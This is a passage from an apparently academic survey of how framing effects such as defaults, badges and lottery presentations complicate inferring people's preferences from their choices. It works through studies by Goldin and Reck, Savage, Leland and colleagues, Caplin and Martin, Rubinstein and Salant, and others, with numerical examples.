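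| All four; consistency is unrelated to preference | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| All four; consistency is unrelated to preference among employees with the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four; only the stakes determine who is consistent within each such group | 56.1% | 69.2% |

Under the four core assumptions, a majority of employees prefers enrolment as long as about one in forty inconsistent employees does. This requirement is very weak, but it is met only because the opt-in share was already so close to one half. The choice of a default matters most for the inconsistent employees, but for them the core assumptions allow any answer. Only the estimates in the last three rows, which range from 56.1% to 77.7%, imply that automatic enrolment gives more of them what they want.

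Goldin and Reck found evidence that consistency is related to preference. In groups where a higher share of employees were consistent, more of the consistent employees preferred enrolment. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than otherwise similar employees earning under $20,000, and consistent employees in the higher-paid group were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment than those in the lower-paid group. Unless the relationship is reversed within groups, 77.7% is too high an estimate of the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment.

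The model behind the last row assumes that every employee in a group faces the same cost of departing from the default and that the benefits of enrolment are normally distributed. Employees are consistent if their benefit or loss from enrolling is larger than the cost. To illustrate with the whole workforce as one group, let μ be the average benefit of enrolling, σ the standard deviation and γ the cost. Since 49.1% have a benefit above γ, γ is about 0.02σ above μ. Since 14.1% have a loss of more than γ, −γ is about 1.08σ below μ. Solving the two equations gives μ ≈ 0.53σ and γ ≈ 0.55σ, which means about 70% of employees would benefit from enrolling. Goldin and Reck do this calculation for each group and combine the results to get 69.2%, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

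If costs also differ between employees, the estimate moves away from this figure and towards the one that assumes consistency and preference are unrelated, so in this sense the two assumptions are opposite extremes of one model. But because the model's bell curve is symmetric, the majority of a group always prefers the same option as the majority of its consistent choosers. The model therefore rules out some differences in stakes, such as those in the example of 100 people, where most supporters of x had mild preferences and most supporters of y had strong ones.

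The four core assumptions are also open to question in these data. The firm did not assign employees to policies at random, and the two groups differed somewhat. About 58% of those who joined after the change earned less than $30,000, against 48% of those who joined before. Lower-paid employees were less keen to enrol, so the raw figures probably understate the effect of the change slightly. Comparing employees with the same pay, age, sex and race accounts for the difference in pay.

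Frame separability would fail if employees took the default as their employer's advice and changed their minds about saving. Goldin and Reck think this unlikely, because employees who had joined earlier did not move their contributions to the new default rate. Enrolment was higher under the opt-out policy in every group defined by pay, age, sex and race, which is consistent with monotonicity. This is a weak test, because it would detect frame-defiers only if they outnumbered the people who follow the default in some group.

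### Biases that every frame shares

A choice can survive a change of frame and still be a mistake. Suppose someone can have $100 now or $120 next month, and the researcher varies which payment is the default. This person thinks a payment is worth 5% less if it comes a month later, but when money is available immediately, they mark down later payments by a further 20%. The $120 then feels like about $91, so they take the $100 under either default. Without the extra markdown, the $120 is worth $114 and is the better choice. Goldin and Reck use a case of this kind to show where their consistency principle fails. Their method removes the effect of the frames the researcher varies but leaves any other bias in place.

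Bernheim and Rangel's rule has the same difficulty. If the default is the only frame in the data, the rule ranks the $100 above the $120. An analyst could also have the person choose a month in advance, when both payments are far enough away that the extra markdown does not apply. The person would then choose the $120, and the rule would no longer rank the two payments. Trying more frames can thus expose a shared bias, but the rule still does not produce the correct ranking.

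Inattention can have the same effect. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) cites a 2012 model of limited attention in which an analyst who applied Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would infer the wrong preference. This could happen if shoppers never scroll far enough to see y. They would choose x whatever badge or default the shop adds, even if they would have preferred y.

Among the pension plan's lowest-paid employees under 30, a majority of the consistent choosers preferred not to enrol. This could reflect a shared bias towards putting off saving, or it could be sensible, since employees who left within two years lost the firm's contributions. Goldin and Reck found that in groups whose consistent choosers were less keen on enrolment, employees were also less likely to be at the firm two years later, and this relationship explained over 90% of the variation between groups. This fits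 the second explanation well but does not exclude the first, because younger and lower-paid employees might change jobs more often and also be more prone to put off saving.

### When choice is random

Goldin and Reck assume that each person has one fixed answer under each frame. If choice is partly random, a person may by chance give the same answer under both frames or appear to defy the frame.

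Imagine that all the customers in the privacy example are exactly alike. Each has a 65% chance of sharing data under opt-out and a 40% chance under opt-in, and chance operates independently in the two cases. If a researcher could see every customer under both policies, the results would look like this:

| | Refuses under opt-in | Shares under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses under opt-out | 21% | 14% |
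| Shares under opt-out | 39% | 26% |

In this case, 47% of customers would appear consistent and 14% would appear to be frame-defiers, although all the customers are alike. A researcher who saw each customer only once would observe the same 40% and 65% as before and conclude that 75% were consistent and that 53% of these preferred sharing. Yet either all the customers prefer sharing or none do, so the true share is 100% or 0%, and both fall outside the bounds of 40% and 65%. The bounds are valid only if anyone who chooses against the frame prefers what they choose, and here such a choice can be pure chance.

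Monotonicity is easier to defend if the random part of a choice would have been the same under either frame. For example, a customer in a trusting mood would have been in that mood whichever policy the company had. If the frame then only adds to the appeal of one option, nobody defies it, but the formula describes people's moods on the day, not their lasting preferences. In the earlier random utility example, a bonus for y cut the probability of choosing x from 62.5% to 37.5%. If everyone in a population chose this way, the formula would class 75% of people as consistent and find them evenly split between x and y, even though each person prefers x on average.

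This matters more when the noise is large compared with the differences between people. If most people have a clear and steady preference, chance affects only the few who are close to indifferent, and the formula remains roughly right. But in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, most participants changed at least one answer even though the frame stayed the same. In choices like those, a person's answers under two frames are poor evidence of a preference if they match, or of a framing effect if they differ.

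Observing each person many times under each frame would solve this problem, though people might remember their earlier answers. The researcher could then estimate p_f(x, y) and p_g(x, y) for each person and apply the choice-probability version of Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The rule would still not rank x and y for anyone who chose x most of the time under one frame and y most of the time under the other.

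## The view that the clearer or more informative frame should be trusted

After a majority reversal, Bernheim and Rangel's rule can rank the two options only if the analyst has a reason to exclude one of the frames. An obvious reason is that people understand the options better under the other frame. On this view, people have a preference and try to act on it, but some frames hide things they would want to consider. The view is hard to apply because the analyst has to say which frame is clearer without first deciding which choice is right.

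### Savage and the lottery tickets

In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage presented his theory of rational choice under uncertainty at a symposium in Paris. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs the episode in detail.

| | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
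| First choice | Gamble 1 | $500,000 for certain |
| | Gamble 2 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | Gamble 3 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing |
| | Gamble 4 | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which contradicts his own theory. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone who maximises expected utility and prefers Gamble 1 must have

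u(500,000) > 0.1 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 u(500,000) > 0.1 u(2,500,000). A preference for Gamble 4 requires the opposite inequality.

Savage later redrew the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
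| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble, so Savage ignored them. In both choices, the remaining tickets offer either a sure $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

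Savage's own preference between Gambles 3 and 4 reversed when the frame changed. He trusted the tickets because they isolated what his decision would change. He gave an everyday example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85, which seems small next to the price of the car. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would not spend $93.85 on a radio.

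The tickets left open which choice to change, since someone who preferred the ten chances in eleven could have become consistent by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage had to consult his own taste, which Dietrich and colleagues treat as another immediate reaction to a presentation. The list of probabilities makes it easy to compare a 90% and an 89% chance of nothing, which look almost the same. The table draws attention to ticket 1, on which Gamble 3 pays $500,000 and Gamble 4 pays nothing. A conclusion based on the reaction to the table is only as secure as that reaction. Savage still felt drawn to his first choices and granted that in one important sense preferences cannot be in error.

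Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage reasoned his way to a new preference, but deny that his case entitles economists to correct other people's choices. An analyst who sees two inconsistent choices can tell that at least one has to change. To know which one, the analyst needs evidence that the person made a mistake in arriving at one of the choices.

### Lotteries that are easier to compare

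Sometimes there is an independent standard for the right choice. In a later experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described lotteries as boxes of coloured marbles and gave one group of people these two options:

| | 90% | 6% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Option B | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

Option B is at least as good as A in every column and better in two, and all 88 participants chose it. Another group of 124 saw the same lotteries with identical outcomes merged within each option, so that A had a 3% chance of losing $15 and B had a 7% chance of winning $45. In this version, 58% chose A. Anyone who prefers more money to less prefers B, whatever their attitude to risk, so the majority choice in the merged version does not reflect preferences.

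Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, turn this contrast into a general definition. A minimal frame merges identical prizes and uses as few columns as possible. To build a transparent frame, one sets aside the prizes and probabilities that both lotteries share, lines up the remaining prizes from best to worst, and splits them until the two probabilities in each column are equal. For a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, the two frames are:

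| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal frame | $30 (25%), $0 (75%) | $40 (20%), $0 (80%) |
| Transparent frame | $30 (20%), $30 (5%), $0 (75%) | $40 (20%), $0 (5%), $0 (75%) |

Savage's table implies that one ticket decides both lotteries, which a transparent frame does not. This might matter to a person who expects to regret missing a prize, and if it does, the table changes the options as well as their presentation.

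Leland and colleagues compared the frames by having 137 students choose from 100 pairs of lotteries. Each student then played one for real money. In twelve comparisons where the theory predicted a difference, the share choosing the riskier lottery was on average 30.9 percentage points higher under the minimal frame. Many of the effects reversed the majority choice.

| | Minimal frame | Transparent frame |
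|---|---|---|
| Chose the worse lottery when one was plainly better (three pairs) | 57–81% | 2–3% |
| Chose the riskier lottery in problems like Allais's second choice (four pairs) | 61–77% | 22–34% |
| Chose the riskier lottery when the chances of winning were smallest (two pairs) | 61–69% | 31–32% |

The first row is strong evidence for the transparent frame. In the other two rows, neither lottery is plainly better, because one has the larger prize and the other the larger chance of winning. The case for the transparent frame in those rows is that the students' choices agreed with expected utility theory more often under it, as they did in all twelve comparisons.

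That evidence is weaker than it looks. Eight of the twelve comparisons tested whether students who chose a certain prize over a gamble also chose the safer lottery when both chances of winning were smaller. Since at least 87% chose the certain prize, any frame that pushed people towards safer lotteries would have made them more consistent, whether or not they understood the options better. In the Allais-type problems, the transparent frame often replaced one inconsistency with another. Expected utility theory implies that lowering a prize the two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them. But in three of the four problems, when that prize fell to zero in the transparent frame, significantly more students switched from the riskier lottery to the safer one than the other way round. In one problem, the percentage choosing the riskier lottery fell from 41% to 22%. Leland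 and colleagues know of no theory that predicts this pattern.

Leland and colleagues also acknowledge that any definition of transparency rests on a normative theory, and that someone with a different theory might want a different definition. Setting aside what two lotteries share makes a choice clearer only if the shared part should not matter. Expected utility theory assumes that it should not, but people who choose like Allais's respondents appear to reject that assumption. It would be circular to call the frame transparent because choices under it fit the theory, and then cite those choices as support for the theory. Leland and colleagues avoid the crudest form of this circularity by defining the frame by its layout instead of the choices it produces, but they picked the layout with the theory in mind.

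In *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, Esponda and Vespa (2023) go beyond lotteries to study problems in which a person's choice matters only in some circumstances, including auctions in which people bid too much. They find that the anomalies arise largely because people choose differently when the presentation focuses on those circumstances, as Savage focused on the first eleven tickets. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes mixed results from varying the presentation of the Allais problem itself.

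### Informed choices as a benchmark

Economists can look for informed choices instead of orderly ones. They find or create a situation in which people know the relevant facts, treat the choices made there as preferences, and measure how far choices under another frame depart from them. In *Salience and Taxation* (2009), Chetty, Looney and Kroft compare what shoppers buy when the price tag includes sales tax with what they buy when the shop adds the tax at the till. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015), Allcott and Taubinsky use as their benchmark the light bulb choices of people who have learned what each bulb costs to run.

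Using the clearer frame as the benchmark is easiest to defend when one option is worse for everybody. Caplin and Martin (2020), in *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, describe a health insurance experiment by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor in which some plans cost more than others whatever care a person needed. A plain description of the deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying, cut the share who chose these plans from 48% to 18%.

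Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi extend the approach to cases where the right choice depends on the person. They ask people to value the same investment in a simple and a complex frame. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball 2020) gives an example in which the simple offer is $24 in 15 days and the complex one is $10 invested for 15 days at 6% a day, compounded daily, which comes to within a few cents of $24. The person's own valuation in the simple frame is the benchmark, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much that person should pay for $24 in 15 days. An early version of the study found that the same people's valuations in the two frames differed by 10% to 15%.

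Suppose someone would pay $20 for the simple offer but only $17.50 for the complex one. At a price of $19 they would accept the first and refuse the second. If the simple frame reflects their preference, refusing the complex offer costs them a dollar.

But a simpler frame removes only some mistakes, and those may have been offsetting others. Suppose this person gives too little weight to money that arrives later, so they would pay only $20 for the $24 even though it is really worth $22 to them. A second person is equally impatient but overestimates compound growth, and would pay $22 for the complex offer. At a price of $21, the second person would rightly buy under the complex frame but wrongly decline under the simple one. Benjamin and colleagues raise this possibility for their own method and compare it to the theory of the second best in economics, which holds that a partial move towards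 ideal conditions need not improve the outcome.

Frames also can't always be ranked on a single scale of clarity. In a study of prepaid cards that Caplin and Martin summarise, one revised description let many people identify the best card. A second revision, designed to reduce detail further, helped people avoid the worst card. Which description is more informative then depends on how common each mistake is and how much it costs.

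In the disease problem, neither wording is obviously clearer. Readers must work out for themselves that 400 people will die in the lives-saved wording, or that 200 will live in the deaths wording. A benchmark would need a third version that stated both facts, and their order might also affect choices. The vaccination experiment did include a third version, without a preset answer, but removing a default does not by itself give people more information about vaccines.

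### Ranking frames by what people choose in each state

Caplin and Martin propose a test that requires no prior judgement about which option is better or which frame is clearer. It uses data on what people choose in each state, or version of the facts they might face. In their hypothetical example, employees choose between a Value plan with a low premium and a Premium plan with a low deductible. Half the time, the Premium plan also offers better access to doctors. The employer describes the deductibles either in the usual way or in plain language.

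| Share choosing the Premium plan | Usual description | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Same access to doctors | 20% | 10% |
| Premium plan has better access | 80% | 30% |

When the Premium plan has better access, the majority choice reverses between the two descriptions. In this example, the usual description is more trustworthy than the plain-language one, though one might expect the opposite.

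The proof assumes that people do as well as they can with what they know. Let v be the utility of the Value plan, and let s and b be the utilities of the Premium plan with the same and with better access. Under the usual description, access is better in 80% of the cases where people choose the Premium plan, and the same in 80% of the cases where they choose the Value plan. Hence

0.2s + 0.8b ≥ v

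v ≥ 0.8s + 0.2b.

If the first inequality failed, people who now choose the Premium plan would do better by always taking the Value plan. The same argument, with the plans swapped, supports the second inequality. Together, the inequalities imply that b ≥ v ≥ s, so the Premium plan is at least as good as the Value plan when it has better access, and no better when it does not.

Moving some people at random, without regard to access, turns the choices made under the usual description into exactly those in the plain-language column. This requires moving 63.3% of those who chose the Premium plan to the Value plan, and 3.3% of those who chose the Value plan to the Premium plan. With better access, for example, the Premium plan's share goes from 80% to 80 − 50.7 + 0.7 = 30%. The two inequalities imply that neither move can raise average utility, so the usual description is at least as good as plain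 language for every set of utilities that fits the data. If s, v and b are 0, 1 and 2, average utility is 1.3 under the usual description and 1.1 under plain language, compared with 1.5 for people who always know which plan has better access.

The plain wording might have this effect by drawing attention to deductibles and away from doctors. An analyst who assumed the Value plan was always better would see its overall share rise from 50% to 80% and conclude that the plain wording helped.

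The test can rank two frames even when choices under one are not a scrambled version of choices under the other. Caplin and Martin derive a broader condition, which a computer can check by solving a system of linear equations. They generated random data sets for the two-plan example. About half were consistent with some set of utilities, and the condition ranked the frames in about two-thirds of those.

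Ordinary choice data rarely meet the test's conditions. The observer must know which state each person faced, and people whose choices are pooled must have the same utilities. The frame must not carry information about the state, as a default would if employees took it as a sign that their employer had found a good plan. People must also know from experience how often each state occurs and how reliable their own impressions are. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2011) gives an example in which this last condition fails. One of two prizes is in the first position 80% of the time, but people choose each position half the time wherever the prizes are. Someone who preferred either prize should always choose the position where it is more likely to be, so no preference between the prizes explains the choices.

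The test also needs more than one state. If access to doctors never varied and people sometimes chose each plan, the assumption that they do as well as they can would imply that each plan was at least as good as the other. The two would then be equally good, a case the test excludes. The test therefore cannot be applied to the original disease problem, in which every student chose between the same two programmes. A researcher could vary how many people the sure programme saves and see whether choices follow that number more closely under one wording than the other. But if one wording also pushed people strongly towards the gamble, there might be no single set of utilities that fitted both wordings, and the test would then give no ranking.

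Choices in this model are random because information is imperfect. In a random utility model, they can be random because tastes change, and Caplin and Martin's observer would mistake a person whose tastes vary from day to day for someone badly informed.

### Showing people their conflicting answers

Savage judged his first choice an error because he no longer wanted to make it after thinking it through. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote, similarly defines behaviour as rational for a person if they do not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Experimenters have applied this idea since the 1960s by showing people their inconsistent choices and letting them revise those choices.

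Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions offered the same lotteries in different forms, such as a two-stage gamble and the equivalent single-stage one. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to make the same choice in both questions or different choices. Students could change either answer, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students invited back repeated the procedure.

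Among those 237, inconsistencies between frames fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%, and circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the original violations were mistakes.

Students may instead have guessed that the researchers wanted consistent answers. As a check, the researchers also let students revise pairs that were already consistent, which made up about half of the total. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of inconsistent pairs, so the offer of a revision had little effect by itself. Seeing two conflicting answers may still have made students feel that the answers ought to match. But a general wish to please the researchers should have reduced every kind of inconsistency, and one kind did not decline at all, even after repeated rounds.

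That exception involved reference points, in particular whether an outcome that could have happened but didn't should affect a choice. Tversky and Kahneman also explain the disease problem by a change of reference point. People may give up a reference point set by wording more easily than one set by what might have happened, but the result is a reason not to assume that they will disown every framing effect once they notice it.

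Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the revisions also reduced the variance of the students' errors by 70%, with no systematic change in their average risk aversion, although the estimates of that average are noisy. In contrast, the transparent frames used by Leland and colleagues made people choose safer lotteries much more often. Reducing symmetric noise cannot by itself change which option most people choose. If a clearer frame does change it, an analyst who trusts that frame has to explain why the new mean utility difference, or the new shape of the noise, is the right one.

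Less random choice under a frame is not evidence that the mean utility difference under that frame matches the person's preference. Suppose a person prefers x to y by 0.2. Under a confusing frame, the momentary utility of x minus that of y is spread evenly from −1.8 to 2.2, so they choose x 55% of the time. Under a simple frame that subtracts 0.4 from the appeal of x, the difference is spread evenly from −0.7 to 0.3, so they choose y 70% of the time. Their choices are less random under the simple frame, but only the confusing frame is preference-consistent.

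Revision could settle such a case if people reliably moved towards the option they prefer, but they revise under a frame too. Someone who sees the Allais problem as a table of tickets may switch from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and might switch back after another look at the list of probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that students went back and forth over successive rounds, but every round used the same kind of screen. A stronger test would randomly assign people to different ways of seeing their conflicting answers and compare their final choices.

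## The view that the distortion should be modelled and reversed

An analyst who knows how a frame distorts choices can work back to the preference, even if people choose badly under every frame in the data. Similarly, someone whose bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high can subtract two kilos. Learning how the frame distorts choices is hard, because nobody can test it on a preference they already know, as they could test the scale with a known weight.

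### Describing a choice by its options and its frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) supplied a notation for this approach in *(A, f)*. Economists usually describe a choice by the set A of available options, to which Salant and Rubinstein add the frame f, giving the pair (A, f). A model of behaviour then specifies which option the person picks for every pair.

In one of their examples, each option has a utility, plus a bonus that counts only when the option is the default. Suppose the bonus is 2 for both x and y. Someone who rejects x when it is the default must like y better by more than 2. Someone who accepts whichever option is the default has utilities for x and y that differ by at most 2, in either direction. Even an analyst who knows the size of the bonus cannot tell which option this person prefers.

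The result is different when a person notices options in a fixed order, considers only the first few, and takes the best of those. If they choose x when they consider one option and y when they consider both, they prefer y. But the analyst can infer this only by knowing how many options the person considered each time. Otherwise, the person might equally well have noticed y first and preferred x. Salant and Rubinstein show that a ranking built from such choices, ignoring the frame, treats the order of attention and the order of preference identically.

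### Which preferences could have produced the choices

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, turn this idea into a general method. The analyst starts with a conjecture about how people's choices or statements depart from their preferences. The conjecture specifies all the rankings a person might display for each possible true ranking of the options. The analyst keeps every true ranking that could have produced all the rankings the person displayed, and rejects the conjecture if none could.

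Suppose someone ranks three political parties as Left, Centre, Right, and on another occasion as Centre, Right, Left. An observer conjectures that each reported ranking differs from the true one by at most one swap of neighbouring parties. Such a swap cannot reverse the order of two parties and leave them two places apart. If the conjecture is right, the person must prefer Centre to Left, because the second ranking puts Left two places below Centre, and Left to Right, because the first puts Right two places below Left. Their true ranking is then Centre, Left, Right, which they never reported.

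The method can also conclude that someone prefers one option to another even though they ranked the two the other way round every time. Suppose someone ranks four options c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. They put b above a both times, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would favour b. The observer conjectures that whenever this person reverses two options, they also reverse the order of each relative to every option in between. A person whose true ranking is c, a, b, d could then have swapped a and b on the first occasion and reversed the whole ranking on the second. Rubinstein and Salant prove that, under this conjecture, every true ranking that fits both reports puts a above b.

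A milder conjecture is that highlighting an option, for instance by placing it near the cashier, can only raise it in a person's ranking. If so, the analyst learns about preferences only when a person ranks an option that is not highlighted above another option. Goldin and Reck rely on the same reasoning when they count people who choose against the frame.

### When choices reveal the best frame

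In *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, Benkert and Netzer (2018) ask when an analyst who knows the right model of behaviour can tell which frame leads to the best choices. Their 2015 working paper of the same title contrasts two models that look similar.

In the limited search model, a website lists four products, two on the first page of results and two on the second. The shopper looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available, and chooses the available product they like best on the page they use. The frame is which products appear on the first page. The analyst can build a ranking for each frame by watching what the shopper buys when different products are out of stock.

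| Products on first page | Ranking that fits the choices | What the analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a, b, c, d | Prefers a to b, and c to d |
| a and d | a, d, c, b | Prefers a to d, and c to b |

The shopper likes both a and c better than b and d, so the best first page shows a and c. Neither frame in the data had this first page, but the analyst can recommend it without knowing whether the shopper prefers a or c.

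The other model is satisficing, in which a person goes through the options in order and takes the first that is good enough. If none is, they go back and take the best. If a and c are both good enough, the person takes whichever comes first, regardless of which they prefer. The analyst can therefore try every possible order without learning which of the two the person prefers.

Benkert and Netzer assume that for every possible preference, some frame leaves choices undistorted, though the frame may differ between preferences. They prove that a complete set of observations then identifies the best frame if and only if it identifies the preference. If two different preferences lead to the same choices under every frame, no frame can be best for both, because people with those preferences would choose differently from each other under a frame that distorted neither.

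The failure is more severe with satisficing, because the analyst cannot rule out any frame as worse than another. The ranking a person displays under any one order of presentation could be their true ranking, in which case that order causes no mistakes. The same is true of someone who always takes the default when choosing between two options.

Small changes in a model can reverse these results. Rubinstein and Salant also study satisficing, but in their example a person always sees the options in alphabetical order and has standards that vary from day to day. The changes in standards reveal a preference that changes in order could not. The person chooses c over a on Mondays and a over c on Fridays. Since the person sees a first, they must have rejected it on Monday as not good enough, so they prefer c.

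Even when choices can identify the best frame, the analyst may need to observe them under many frames. In the limited search model, two or three frames are always enough. But Benkert and Netzer construct other models that require one fewer frame than there are possible rankings of the options, or 23 frames for four options.

When there are only two options, one on each page, a shopper with limited search always takes the one on the first page if it is available, so the choice reveals nothing about which option they prefer. A majority reversal between two options is therefore hard to interpret with models in which each person's choice is fixed. Choice probabilities provide more information, but using it requires further assumptions.

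### A boost for the framed option

In Cheung and Masatlioglu's model, framing can only add to an option's utility. With two options, x and y, there are four frames, because a shop can put a badge on x, on y, on both or on neither. If everyone in a population maximises boosted utility, the share choosing x is never higher than when only x has a badge, and never lower than when only y does. Cheung and Masatlioglu show that any four shares that meet these conditions fit the model.

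In one of their examples, 70% of people choose x when only x has a badge, 10% when only y does, 60% when neither does and 40% when both do. According to the model, 60% prefer x, because without badges people act on their ordinary utilities. If the analyst has only the first two figures, the share who prefer x could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. These are the same bounds as Goldin and Reck's, because a boost that is never negative implies frame monotonicity.

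Data on more than two products can refute the model in less obvious ways. Suppose 70% of people buy product a when no product has a badge, 45% when only b has one, 45% when only c has one, and 10% when both b and c do. Under the model, anyone who abandons a when both rivals have badges would also abandon it if only the rival they switch to had one. Each badge alone lowers a's share by 25 percentage points, so both together can lower it by at most 50, to 20%. The observed share of 10% is below the minimum the model allows.

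### Working back from two shares

To get a single figure instead of a range, Cheung and Masatlioglu use a model that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each option has a positive weight, and people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In one special case, framing an option multiplies its weight by a number, k, that is the same for every option.

The privacy example from Goldin and Reck, in which 40% of customers share their data under opt-in and 65% under opt-out, shows how this works. Treat the default as the framed option, and let r be the weight of sharing divided by the weight of privacy when neither is framed. The odds of sharing, meaning the share who choose it divided by the share who do not, are

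k × r = 0.65/0.35 ≈ 1.86 under opt-out

r/k = 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.67 under opt-in.

Multiplying the two equations eliminates k and gives r² ≈ 1.24, so r is about 1.11, the geometric mean of the two odds. Without any framing, the proportion of people choosing to share their data would be 1.11/2.11, or about 53%. Dividing one equation by the other shows that being the default multiplies an option's weight by about 1.67.

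This is the logit model in a different notation, and the two frames shift the log odds equally far in opposite directions. The geometric mean therefore always favours the same option as a simple average, which is 52.5% here. For the pension plan, where 49.1% enrolled under opt-in and 85.9% under opt-out, the formula gives about 71%. Goldin and Reck's bell-curve model gave a similar figure, about 70%, for the workforce as a single group because it also assumes that the two defaults have equal and opposite effects.

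### If one option gets a bigger boost

Customers might follow a default more readily when it lets them use the site immediately than when it protects their privacy. Suppose being the default multiplies the weight of sharing by k₁ and the weight of privacy by k₂. The odds of sharing are then k₁ × r under opt-out and r/k₂ under opt-in, so there are three unknowns and only two equations. Every row of this table reproduces the observed 65% and 40%.

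| Multiplier for sharing (k₁) | Multiplier for privacy (k₂) | Share choosing to share data without framing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.79 | 65% |
| 1.18 | 2.36 | 61% |
| 1.67 | 1.67 | 53% |
| 1.86 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 2.36 | 1.18 | 44% |
| 2.79 | 1.00 | 40% |

The majority preference changes once the multiplier for sharing is about 24% larger than the one for privacy. A larger sample of customers would make the two estimated shares more precise but would not show which row is correct.

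A third frame would. Cheung and Masatlioglu use choices with nothing framed, which give r directly, and the other two frames then give the two multipliers. They also derive a condition that links all four frames in the two-option case:

odds with both framed × odds with neither framed = odds with only x framed × odds with only y framed.

This means that an analyst who never sees an unframed choice can use one in which both options are framed. Suppose 65% buy x when only x has a badge, 40% when only y does, and 60% when both do. The odds of buying x when neither has a badge are then 1.86 × 0.67/1.5, or about 0.83, which implies that only 45% would buy x. An analyst who treated the choice with two badges as neutral would have wrongly concluded that most people would buy x without badges. This method doesn't work for defaults, because a company cannot make both sharing and privacy the default.

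All these calculations treat the boost as a distortion. Cheung and Masatlioglu note that the same mathematics describes a product that improves when it is "framed", for instance because it comes with same-day delivery or a discount. An analyst cannot tell from choices alone whether a boost misleads people or gives them a good reason to choose the product. If a "best-seller" badge is useful evidence of quality, removing the boost also removes information that shoppers would want to use.

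### Rival models and hidden assumptions

The main objection to this approach is that different models can fit the same choices and imply different preferences. In a simple example from Benkert and Netzer, one model assumes that people choose what they prefer under frame f and the opposite under frame g, and the other assumes the reverse. If a person picks x under f and y under g, the first model implies that they prefer x and the second that they prefer y. An analyst who considers both models possible therefore learns nothing about the preference, although one who was sure of either model could identify it.

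Such a pair of models is artificial, but the table for the privacy example shows the same problem with more plausible ones. Goldin and Reck object that conclusions about what people prefer often depend on choosing between models that are hard to tell apart by observation. Rubinstein and Salant suggest extending their method to probabilities and selecting the model with the best fit, but that would not settle the choice in the privacy example, because all six rows of the table fit perfectly.

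Modellers reply that other methods also depend on a model, even if nobody writes it down. Rubinstein and Salant point out that the usual practice of inferring preferences directly from choices assumes that people always act on their true ranking. An analyst who averages choices across two frames to find the preferred option must assume something about the distortions, such as that they are equal and opposite. One who trusts choices made without a default assumes that removing the default introduces no distortion of its own. Benkert and Netzer argue that even standard welfare economics has to rely on a conjecture, not itself derived from choices, about how choices relate to well-being.

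This reply is convincing for anyone who wants to infer a hidden preference from choices, but it applies less well to Bernheim and Rangel, who define welfare by the choices themselves. It also doesn't show that a detailed model is as safe as a few weak assumptions. Goldin and Reck's assumptions hold whether some people consider only the default or being the default adds to an option's utility, as long as each person's choice under a given frame is fixed. A researcher who relies on these assumptions doesn't have to decide between the two accounts, but gets only a range for the share of customers who prefer to share their data.

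Evidence other than choices can help decide between models. Benkert and Netzer suggest eye-tracking and browsing records, which could show whether shoppers ever opened the second page of results. Response times could also help, because evidence-accumulation models predict how long a decision takes as well as its outcome. However, recording where people look is easier than measuring how much a default inflates an option's appeal. In the University of Zurich's *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions*, Netzer says that knowledge in economics, psychology and neuroscience is not yet good enough to settle whether it makes sense to change frames to improve people's choices.

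Rubinstein and Salant also assume that the person has an underlying preference. With only two frames, the equal-boost formula cannot test this assumption, because it fits any two shares strictly between 0 and 100% as long as each option is at least as popular when the frame favours it as when the frame favours its rival. If customers had no view about data sharing until they saw the form, and 40% agreed to it under one frame and 65% under the other, an analyst would still calculate that 53% prefer to share.

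## The view that no single preference lies behind the frames

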